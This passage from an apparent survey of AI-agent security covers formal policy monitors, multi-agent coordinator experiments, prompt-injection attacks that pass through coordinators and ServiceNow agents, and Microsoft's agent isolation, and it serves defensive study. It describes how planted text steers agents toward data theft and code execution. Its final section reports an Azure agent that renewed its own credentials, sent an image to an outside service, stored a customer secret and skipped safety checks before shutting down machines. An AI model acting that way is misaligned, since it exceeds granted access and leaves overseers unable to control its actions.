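| Revoke them only after reading an email and then a secret | Fails | Fails |
| Allow only listed arguments | Holds | Fails |
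| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Fails | Fails |
| Two models without labels | Fails | Holds |
| Two models with labels | Holds | Holds |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Fails | Fails |
| User approves one exact call | Holds | Holds |

The last result assumes that the model eventually stops obeying planted instructions. The result for marking text applies to a worst-case model that ignores the marks. This is the right assumption for a guarantee, and the result supports the doubts about Aura's markers. Without labels, the two-model design fails to prevent leaks because planted text can get the quarantined model to quote the user's private notes in an answer that the plan was already going to send. Approving a tool fails because the planted instruction can use up the approval before the user's own action does.

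Most of these results hold only for the agents Dongol modeled, but the one for revoking tools covers any plan, provided that the monitor revokes every tool a planted instruction could make the agent call and no later input restores them. Revoking tools also blocks honest work, since an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens a bill can't pay that bill. Limiting payments to a list of known payees blocks fewer honest payments, but a planted instruction could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

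Even an agent with both properties can be unsafe. In another of Dongol's models, a support desk uses a language model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An email that only claims the customer has been verified may pass this check, and the same email then works for every customer. Both properties hold, because the reference would also answer a customer who gave the right credential. Dongol's stronger property, relative robustness, rules out this design because no single email would get two different customers' details from the reference. The design can be fixed by having the model only extract the credential and ordinary code compare it with the correct one.

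### Tether: proofs about the policy, tests for the rest

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of a policy engine that actually runs, whereas Dongol's agents are mathematical models. The engine is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Tether monitors coding agents. The effects of an agent's command can be hard to predict from its text, so Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests. From this record it infers a list of simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

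In the paper's example, an agent may send a status report to a website but must not send the company's inventory. It uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and tries to upload that file again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, although the commands are identical, because the file now carries the inventory's "sensitive" label. The agent can still upload an unrelated public file. The two-state monitor described earlier would have refused that upload once the agent had read any private file.

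The proofs cover two things:

- **The policy language.** Adding a permissive rule can't override a denial, no rule can bypass a policy marked as required, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.
- **The policy used in the tests.** Its 24 rules guarantee seven properties for every starting state and every finite sequence of actions. For example, data labeled "secret" never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights.

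Sistla and colleagues used a language model to help find the proofs of the seven properties. This doesn't weaken the result, because Lean checks each proof.

The trusted computing base is much larger than the proved part. It includes the operating system, the tools that trace system calls and copy files, the network proxy, Lean's own software, and the code that infers the actions. If that code misses a copy, the copy won't carry the original's label, and the policy may allow a forbidden upload. The proofs would still be true, but only about an incomplete list of actions.

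Testing found faults here. Sistla and colleagues ran the monitor on random chains of file operations and also had a language model try to defeat it. They found, for example, that an early version did not track hard links, which give one file several names. Over three versions, the attacking model's success rate fell from 40% to 0%.

They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, the LLM judge in Anthropic's Claude Code:

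| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and could give different verdicts on the same run. But the comparison covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. It excludes runs that use databases or background processes, which Tether can currently only block, and attacks that break no rule about data, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor could handle 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, because someone or something has to judge their content.

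The reported rate of false alarms may also be too low. A language model helped write the policy, and Sistla and colleagues refined it by testing each draft on runs from the benchmarks. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and 17 from operations, such as searches, that opened secret files.

### Agenra and the compromised directory

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) addresses permissions that an agent can use up. In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The policy requires the message to come from a tool called `Sanitize`, which selects the public fields, and the recipient to be the address that a designated directory lists for Alice. It also allows only one attempt, which the monitor counts before the mail tool runs, so the agent can't retry after a failure.

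As in Tether, the core that checks each call is written in Lean. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that an argument with an origin rule comes from the required tool, and that no permission exceeds its quota. Every action needs permission from both the user's list and the application's. Only the designated lookup can supply Alice's address, and a conflicting result cancels that address for the rest of the task. For supported configurations, they also prove that confidential data can reach a public message only through a trusted step such as `Sanitize`. The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time.

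Python code translates the policies, passes calls to the core and runs the tools, and all of it stays trusted. So do the Lean compiler, the descriptions of what each tool does, the people who approve calls, and `Sanitize` itself. The directory has to be trusted too. Suppose an attacker changes Alice's entry in it:

1. The agent looks up Alice, and the directory returns the attacker's address.
2. The monitor stores this address, as its rule requires.
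3. The agent proposes sending the sanitized report there.
4. The address matches the stored one, the message comes from `Sanitize`, and the agent has not yet used its one attempt. The monitor allows the call.

The report goes to the attacker even though the monitor worked correctly. The theorem about the address is still true, because it guarantees only that the address came from the designated lookup. A proof that the report goes to Alice would have to include the directory and everyone who can edit it in the trusted computing base.

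Much of the work on Agenra concerns changes to a policy. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so the agent can no longer delete A and then B, because deleting A uses up the widened permission and the second doesn't cover B. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

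Agenra can certify that a changed policy still allows every sequence of calls the old policy allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test it, and it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. But a certified change can still be unsafe, because it may also allow new sequences. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second message.

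Trials with live agents give less support. In 20 attacked runs each, an unguarded Qwen agent sent out the raw report 15 times and an unguarded Hermes agent once. Agenra reduced both numbers to zero, but so did a simple hand-written guard. With or without a guard, Qwen completed only 5 of its 20 attacked tasks and Hermes 10.

The trials also exposed a gap in an early version of the policy, which didn't require the message to come from `Sanitize`. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the agents' calls, this version allowed five that the handwritten guard refused. Adding the requirement fixed these cases. Proofs that the monitor follows its policy could not have revealed that the requirement was missing.

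### Kairos: holding an action until its effects are clearer

Some actions look harmless until later. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a new version of its code. Legitimate guides include this step too, so a monitor will break legitimate work if it blocks the installation, but allowing it may let in an attack.

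Kairos can postpone the decision. The agent works inside a virtual machine, with the monitor at its boundary. When the agent writes the script, Kairos keeps the new file in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request. A judge, which can be a language model or a person, then uses this evidence to discard the script as well. Unlike in Aura's faster mode, where an action can take effect before the check, only the agent's work inside the machine continues, and nothing becomes permanent until the monitor releases it.

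A fixed policy makes most of the decisions. It releases an action if the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. If an explicit rule forbids an action, the policy refuses it and the judge can't overrule the refusal. All other actions go to the judge. Kairos is an edit automaton in Bauer and colleagues' sense, but it has to decide immediately when the agent can't continue without a result, such as a web page.

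The design offers three guarantees, even if the agent is completely hostile. Every effect on the outside world passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. Hempel and colleagues argue for these guarantees from the design but offer no machine-checked proof. The guarantees assume that the virtual machine has no other way out, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the language model's provider doesn't help the attacker.

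None of this ensures that Kairos releases the right actions. Kairos tracks data by comparing text, so an agent can hide where a secret came from by disguising it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, about the same as with no defense. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything the policy couldn't settle, successful attacks stayed about the same, but completed tasks fell to 42.7%. This is close to CaMeL's 38.0%, which suggests that fixed rules alone block about half of these tasks and that a judge can recover most of them.

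The judge can also be misled. When an attacker rewrote its injections over several rounds, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The successful injections targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, the same kind of task that caused trouble for CaMeL. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so these tests used an adapter in place of the virtual machine. The tests measure the policy and the judge but not the three guarantees.

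On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without Kairos. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps often needed the result of an action that Kairos was still holding.

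## When a worker agent is faulty or hostile: experiments on coordinators

CaMeL, Tether and Kairos all put a separate check between the agents and the outside world. Many multi-agent systems have only a coordinator, a system agent that assigns the work, reads the workers' reports and decides what happens next. In experiments, a coordinator often stops a single worker's accidental errors from spreading. It does much worse against text written to mislead it, and it can pass an attacker's request on to a worker with more authority.

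### Honest mistakes with and without a coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organizing the work:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Central:** a coordinator divides the task among workers and checks their results, over several rounds.
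- **Decentralized:** all the agents exchange messages and debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the workers, who can also message one another.

They tested these arrangements in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had less computation available than an agent working alone.

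Kim and colleagues measured how errors spread by estimating, from the agents' logs, how much extra work came from coordination failures. With a single agent set at 1, the factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centrally coordinated teams. They attribute the low figure for centrally coordinated teams to the coordinator, which checks results before combining them.

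Kim and colleagues also compare the share of tasks that fail. By that measure, independent agents fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates. The average success rates imply that independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, a single agent 53.4% and centrally coordinated teams 53.7%. The coordinator therefore made up for the harm done by splitting the work, but the team did no better on average than one agent.

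The error factor also did not significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency. This is only weak evidence that error spread is unimportant, because the analysis gave each arrangement a single error factor for all six benchmarks.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Central coordinator | Relative change |
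|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

(The tests of software repair and command-line work used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their figures are less certain.)

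Financial analysis is easy to divide among workers, since one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it may take only three steps, each of which depends on the one before. In the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the coordinator assigned separate workers to look up the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a task that one agent could have finished alone.

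Most of the gain on financial analysis came from dividing the work, with or without a coordinator. Decentralized teams outperformed the single agent by 74.5%, and independent agents outperformed it by 57%. On web research and office tasks, decentralized teams did better than centrally coordinated ones.

In a smaller experiment on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in the same team. With models from all three companies, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. A good coordinator apparently can't make up for what its workers fail to find.

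### One faulty worker, or one error that everyone shares

The errors in these tests arose on their own, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues had earlier introduced them deliberately in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). In some runs they rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to notice. In others they intercepted its messages and, by default, corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. They tested six multi-agent systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, mathematics, translation and grading other models' answers.

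Performance fell by 23.7% in systems where agents work in a chain, by 10.5% in flat systems where they all talk to one another, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. Huang and colleagues explain that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of an answer, so it is more likely to notice that one is wrong.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two that argue over the same problem before a judge. In the chains, it was the programmer whose code the later agents had to test. Some of the hierarchies' advantage may therefore come from having a second opinion. Redundancy can help other structures too. When Huang and colleagues added an agent that reviews messages and told the others to challenge what they receive, the most vulnerable systems recovered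 up to 96.4% of the performance they had lost.

Huang and colleagues also never made the final decision-maker faulty. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in LangGraph and CrewAI, two popular frameworks that use a central coordinator. When the notice started with a worker, the infection rate (how widely agents adopted the error) was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. When it started with the coordinator, the rate was 100% in both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a failed orchestrator does more damage than a failed worker.

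Xie and colleagues then planted the notice in the agent that starts the work in each of six frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. Later corrections also came after more contaminated work. In one test, the average was one round for a correction at the second step and 3.9 rounds for a correction at the sixth.

A coordinator can let through an error that began elsewhere. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted false information in six kinds of team, including a hierarchical one, that used several documents to answer questions. When only one agent received the false information, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When the false information was in material shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest of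 the three models was the most accurate without errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points in that case, depending on the team.

These 2026 results support Huang and colleagues on the case they tested, a single faulty worker. But the results also show that the protection depends on where the error enters. If every worker has read the same false document, their reports agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

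*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple formula for what a coordinator can add. Suppose `n` workers each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability `p`, and the coordinator catches each error with probability `d`. If one surviving error ruins the result, then

`P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ`

With four workers that each have a 10% chance of error, the team fails 34% of the time if the coordinator catches no errors, 19% if it catches half, and about 4% if it catches nine in ten. All of the benefit comes from `d`, the share of errors the coordinator catches, so a coordinator that only collects answers adds no protection.

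The formula assumes that workers' errors are independent and that `d` is about the same for every error. Shared false information breaks the first assumption. An attacker can break both by placing text where several workers will read it and wording it so that the coordinator is unlikely to object.

Finding the source of an error is hard even without an attacker. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled an agent and tried to identify it from the team's messages. When they picked the agent whose output had changed most, they were right in only 43% of cases, because the fault also changed the output of agents further along. A method that accounted for this was right in 77%.

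### The coordinator as confused deputy

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested coordinators against hostile content. They assumed that the agents were honest and that the attacker controlled only something the agents might read, such as a web page or an email attachment. They counted an attack as successful if the system ran the attacker's program on the user's machine.

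They used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with settings close to the defaults. AutoGen offers several ways to choose the next agent. Magentic-One and Selector use a language model as the coordinator, while round robin calls the agents in a fixed order. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page, and these shares of the attacks succeeded:

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
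|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

(Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for the five rows, but simple averages of these figures range from 49% to 77%.)

The general cause is that the coordinator trusts reports from its own workers. A worker reads the hostile page and includes some of its text in a report. The coordinator trusts the report, so it acts on the request in that text and assigns it to another worker that can run programs. The request therefore reaches an agent with the authority to run programs, although the first worker lacked that authority and the attacker had none at all. Triedman and colleagues identify this as Hardy's confused deputy. Quick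 Ride's false replies to IsolateGPT's hub exploited the same trust.

Making the individual agents more cautious did not solve the problem. When asked directly for the same harmful action, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out, yet teams running on GPT-4o carried it out in 58% to 90% of the main attacks. Older prompt injections, which give an agent open commands, succeeded at most 1% of the time. The successful attacks targeted the information agents use to coordinate, such as reports on how a step went.

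In some runs, the team went ahead with a harmful program even though one agent had refused to write it or had recognized that it was malicious. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program. Another agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and the agent responsible for execution ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized that a program was malicious and noted this in the code, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the program. Each agent saw part of the problem, and no component was responsible for refusing the final action.

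The round-robin results show that the attack can work without a central coordinator. The agents take turns in a fixed order, and the hostile text spreads because each agent can see part of what the others have written.

Running the whole system in a container, an enclosed environment on the user's machine, protects the machine but not the data inside the container. In tests of data theft on Crew AI, attacks succeeded 3% to 65% of the time, depending on the models and how the hostile text arrived. Attacks generally worked better with GPT-4o as the coordinator than with the weaker GPT-4o mini. Triedman and colleagues suggest that a better coordinator more reliably completes a long series of steps, even when an attacker has supplied them.

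The models in these tests date from 2024, and attacks may succeed much less often against current models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, even without a defense, though those tests used different attacks.

### Now Assist agents that recruited one another

The same weakness appeared in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other internal records, and Now Assist agents can find other agents to help with a task. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that an instruction planted in a ticket could make an agent use this feature to reach others with more powerful tools.

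Three default settings made this possible:

- Both language models available for Now Assist's conversations supported the discovery of other agents.
- Agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team.
- Each agent became discoverable by its teammates when the company published it.

Under a fourth default, agents acted with the privileges of whoever had started the conversation, which determined how much harm could follow, unless the company had changed the setting.

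In Costello's test, a user with few privileges, who was not allowed to read other people's tickets, wrote a ticket containing a planted instruction. An administrator then asked a harmless-looking agent that categorized tickets to process the new one. That agent recruited a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

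ServiceNow's security team replied that the behavior was intended and updated the documentation. Costello agreed, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). Safer defaults would still have prevented the attack, since few administrators are likely to know that their agents can recruit one another.

A kernel would have prevented this only with the right policy. The administrator was entitled to read the restricted ticket and edit the other one, so a check of the administrator's permissions would have allowed both actions. The kernel would have needed a record that the request came from the text of a ticket, which a provenance label could have provided. Alternatively, the categorizing agent could have held a token that only let it read one ticket and set that ticket's category, so it would have had no wider authority to pass on.

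Costello recommends requiring a person to approve each use of powerful tools and putting agents into separate teams by task. Approval stops the attack if the person notices that something is wrong, and separate teams limit which agents a misled agent can recruit. AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring and sells a product for it. The AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, classifies the finding as research into a risk, since nobody has reported a real attack. Its compilers could find no sandboxing, safety evaluations or outside testing for ServiceNow's agents.

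### Coding agents in a mediator's position

Triedman and colleagues studied frameworks in which separate agents report to a coordinator. Li and colleagues argue that many single products already occupy a similar position of trust. They regard an agent as an operating system if it shares the computer's resources among several activities, controls the interface through which those activities reach files and other resources, and keeps information that affects later sessions. Unlike a chatbot, which does none of these things, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT do all three.

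These agents therefore decide what their sub-agents and extensions can reach, as a mediator would, but their design assumes a cooperative model. One of the July 2026 incidents showed that this assumption can fail even without an outside attacker.

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. Only 11 had a full equivalent. Sixty-five were absent, including most of the protections, such as separate privilege levels, limits on resource use and logs that the program cannot alter. The remaining 40 were weaker, changed or new.

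They then ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, some of which bear on coordination. When resuming a saved conversation, all three products accepted a forged entry in it as a message from the user. An agent could also report that it had stopped a task while the underlying process kept running. A coordinator with these weaknesses cannot rely on its records of what the user asked for, or be sure that it has stopped a worker.

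Inherited permissions make this worse. In the attacks on AutoGen and Crew AI, hostile text had to pass from an agent that could read to one that could run programs. In these coding tools, sub-agents inherit all of their parent's permissions, so the agent that reads the hostile page may already be able to do the damage. These experiments tested whether boundaries exist and did not measure how often an attacker could get past them, so they give no success rates to compare with Triedman's.

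### Why containing errors is not the same as resisting attack

In the tests by Huang and colleagues, hierarchical systems lost only 5.5% of their performance when one worker was faulty. This is not evidence of security, since Magentic-One also has a coordinator and ran the attacker's program in up to 88% of trials. The two results are compatible because a test with planted mistakes measures how well a team copes, on average, with errors that are not designed to get past it, while an attacker can study the team and keep whichever message gets through.

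Xie and colleagues measured this difference within the same systems. They gave each team a false claim, sometimes stated plainly and sometimes presented as coming from an authority. In LangGraph, the plain claim reached the final result in at most 11.7% of runs on any set of tasks, while the version that appealed to authority reached it in every run. In CrewAI, which also has a central coordinator, the plain claim got through in at most 3.3% of runs and the authoritative one in 31.7% to 51.7%. Neither having a coordinator nor resisting plain errors therefore shows how well a system will resist an attack.

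Their mathematical model of how errors spread helps explain the contrast. Let `β` be the probability that an agent adopts a false claim after reading a message from another agent that holds it, and let `δ` be the rate at which agents give the claim up again. Let `A` be the matrix that records which agents read which others' messages, and `ρ(A)` its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. A small error starts to grow when

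`β · ρ(A) > δ`

For a coordinator and four workers who exchange messages only with it, `ρ(A)` is 2. If all five agents read one another's messages, it is 4, so central coordination makes it harder for a given error to spread. But an attacker can raise `β` and lower `δ` by choosing wording that agents readily believe and seldom question, however the team is arranged. Xie and colleagues offer the condition as a rough guide to risk, not a guarantee.

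The damage differs too. Most experiments on faulty agents score the final answer, so a wrong intermediate step does no harm if a later agent corrects it. But a payment or a deleted file may be irreversible by the time the coordinator notices, and a good final answer would not make up for it.

Evidence in the other direction is just as limited, because a system can resist attack and still do its job badly. Xie and colleagues compared several defenses, among them a guard modeled on ControlValve, which checks every handover from one agent to another against rules about which handovers are allowed. In outline, this is a kernel for the flow of control. They also tested AGrail, which screens whole messages, a simple instruction to agents to review their own work, and a layer of their own that checks individual claims. These are averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false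 claim:

| Defense | Runs that kept the claim out of the result | Runs that also produced a usable result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Message screening (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Handover rules | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim checking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

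The handover guard kept most false claims out, but usually by preventing the team from finishing. Triedman and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that coordinators are useful largely because they can change course when something goes wrong, and that a defense might block this ability. The result applies to Xie and colleagues' adaptation of ControlValve, so the original may do better.

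The claim-checking layer sits between the agents and splits each message into simple statements. It passes on statements that follow from facts it has already confirmed and returns statements that contradict those facts to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it verifies uncertain statements or forwards them with a warning. Detection alone barely helped. When Xie and colleagues removed the layer's ability to block or return messages, 3.1% of runs kept the false claim out, compared with 2.2% without any defense.

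The layer's good results depend partly on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built for the tests, and the attackers did not adapt to it. The layer also relies on language models to divide messages into statements and judge them. Most importantly for agents that act, it checks whether statements are true and faithful to the task, not whether the receiving agent should be allowed to act on them, so an accurate message could still lead a worker to misuse its authority.

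## Deployed on Windows and Azure: Microsoft's agents

Microsoft has put the power to refuse an agent's action in several places. In its research system UFO², the agent decides when to ask the user. On Windows, the operating system limits what an agent's account can open. In the Azure SRE Agent, services outside the agent's virtual machine hold the passwords and keys. Microsoft also publishes a governance toolkit whose checks usually run inside the agent's own process, but the engineers who built the Azure agent concluded that they could not rely on a check within the agent's reach.

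### UFO²: one coordinator for the desktop

*UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents UFO², a "Desktop AgentOS" that operates Windows applications for a user. Its system agent, the HostAgent, splits a request into subtasks, opens the applications they need and assigns each subtask to an AppAgent, which works in one application. One AppAgent might copy figures from a spreadsheet and another enter them in a web form. When an AppAgent finishes or fails, the HostAgent can retry, change the plan or move on. A successor, *UFO3* (2025), still uses this arrangement for its Windows agent.

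An AppAgent takes screenshots of its application and reads the list of buttons and fields that Windows provides for accessibility tools such as screen readers. It then clicks and types, or calls one of the application's own functions. In one test, exporting a spreadsheet took five steps by clicking and one by calling a function.

Zhang and colleagues compared UFO² with five other agents on two sets of Windows tasks. Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer, was the best of the five:

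| System | Model | Windows Agent Arena (154 tasks) | OSWorld-W (49 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's computer-use model | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| UFO² | GPT-4o | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| UFO² | o1 | 30.5% | 32.7% |

The comparison probably favors UFO². The team had written functions for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as well as 34 help documents with step-by-step instructions for tasks like those in the benchmarks. The models are also old, and current ones would presumably do much better.

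Tasks that span several applications need a coordinator most, but UFO² completed only two of the 22 such tasks in OSWorld-W, and Operator completed one. Another experiment provides better evidence for the HostAgent. Operator's success rate on Windows Agent Arena rose from 20.8% to 26.0% when it served as the HostAgent's only worker. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to clearer subtasks, tips from the HostAgent and a view restricted to one window.

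UFO² enforces very little. An AppAgent is supposed to pause and ask the user before a risky action, such as deleting a file. But the list of risky actions is part of a prompt, and the AppAgent has to recognize when its own action is on the list. If a hostile document misleads the AppAgent, it may never pause. Ordinary code checks that a button is visible and enabled before some clicks, but this doesn't establish that the user would permit the click.

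The agents can work in a separate desktop window, so they don't take over the user's mouse and keyboard. Applications in that window still run with the user's identity and credentials, so a misled agent could open any file the user can. Zhang and colleagues measured success, speed and the number of steps, but did not test the safeguard against hostile text.

### Separate accounts on Windows

Windows uses the account a program runs under to determine whether the program may open a file. If an agent runs under the user's account, Windows cannot distinguish its actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced separate accounts for agents. Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks and types in applications, was one of the first products to use them.

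The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop and a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft says it will defend the workspace's boundaries under its usual criteria for security fixes. An escape should therefore count as a flaw for Microsoft to fix, which is a stronger commitment than UFO² offers for its separate window.

According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent account can reach four kinds of resources:

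- Six of the user's folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), if the user allows it.
- Any folder that every signed-in user of the computer can open, such as the public folders.
- Any application installed for all users. To keep an application away from agents, someone has to install it for specific users only.
- Agent connectors, which are programs that let an agent use an application or a Windows tool. They follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Developers list their connectors in a registry on the computer, through which Windows controls agents' access to them.

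Agent accounts and workspaces are off by default. Only an administrator can turn them on, and the setting applies to everyone who uses the computer. In the first preview, this setting also gave agents read and write access to all six folders. In preview builds since December 2025, agents need the user's permission for this access, and the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. These builds also run registered connectors inside the workspace by default, and agents need the user's permission to run them.

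The choice about file access covers all six folders together, so an agent that only needs to sort holiday photos also gets access to Documents, where the user may keep a medical letter. This falls short of Microsoft's principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Another of its principles is that Windows should be able to verify what agents did using a tamper-evident log, but Microsoft does not present this log as a feature of the preview. Separate accounts do at least make it possible to record which actions were the agent's.

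Microsoft warns that models may produce unexpected outputs, and that prompt injection could lead to stolen data or installed malware. A separate account limits what a misled agent can reach, but doesn't make the agent harder to mislead. If the account is allowed to read Documents and use an email connector, the agent could still send the medical letter to a stranger. Preventing this would take a rule that connects the two permissions, like the two-state monitor described earlier.

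### Containers with a declared policy

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). MXC went further than the agent accounts by letting developers list the files and network addresses an agent needs. Windows enforces the list. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October.

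Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's code and read the production server's configuration, but it may not change that configuration. The container is designed to block such a change even if the agent decides it would be the quickest way to finish, and whether the attempt comes from the model, a plugin or the generated code. Microsoft argues, much as Anderson did, that "an agent cannot be its own security authority," so the policy is outside the agent's control and the agent can't give itself more access.

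A file policy does not check the quality of code, so the agent could still break the site with a faulty change to code it is allowed to edit. The protection also depends on what developers put in the MXC container. They can include the whole agent or only its tools, plugins or generated code, and anything they leave outside keeps its ordinary access.

The strength of the container varies too. The June preview offered fast isolation of a single process, or a separate session cut off from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Small virtual machines were planned but not yet available. When MXC became generally available, some of the tools for managing it were not ready. Microsoft promised that organizations would "soon" be able to distinguish agents from people through Entra, its identity service. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) gives the same timing for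 policies in Intune, which companies use to manage their computers.

### Azure SRE Agent: four failures without an attacker

The Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in services that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) Two of its engineers, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), describe in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* how they rebuilt it after four failures:

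- The agent's access token for GitHub, a site for storing code, expired during a test. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and got a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for reuse.
- The agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the internet. The image was only a test, but it could have contained a customer's data.
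- The agent found a password or key in a customer's code. It quoted this secret in its report and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. A logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead.

None of these involved an attacker. In the original design, code generated by the agent ran on the same machine as the software that controlled the agent and fetched its credentials. Mehta and Agarwal conclude that better checks in that software would not have solved the GitHub problem, because the agent could inspect, modify or avoid them.

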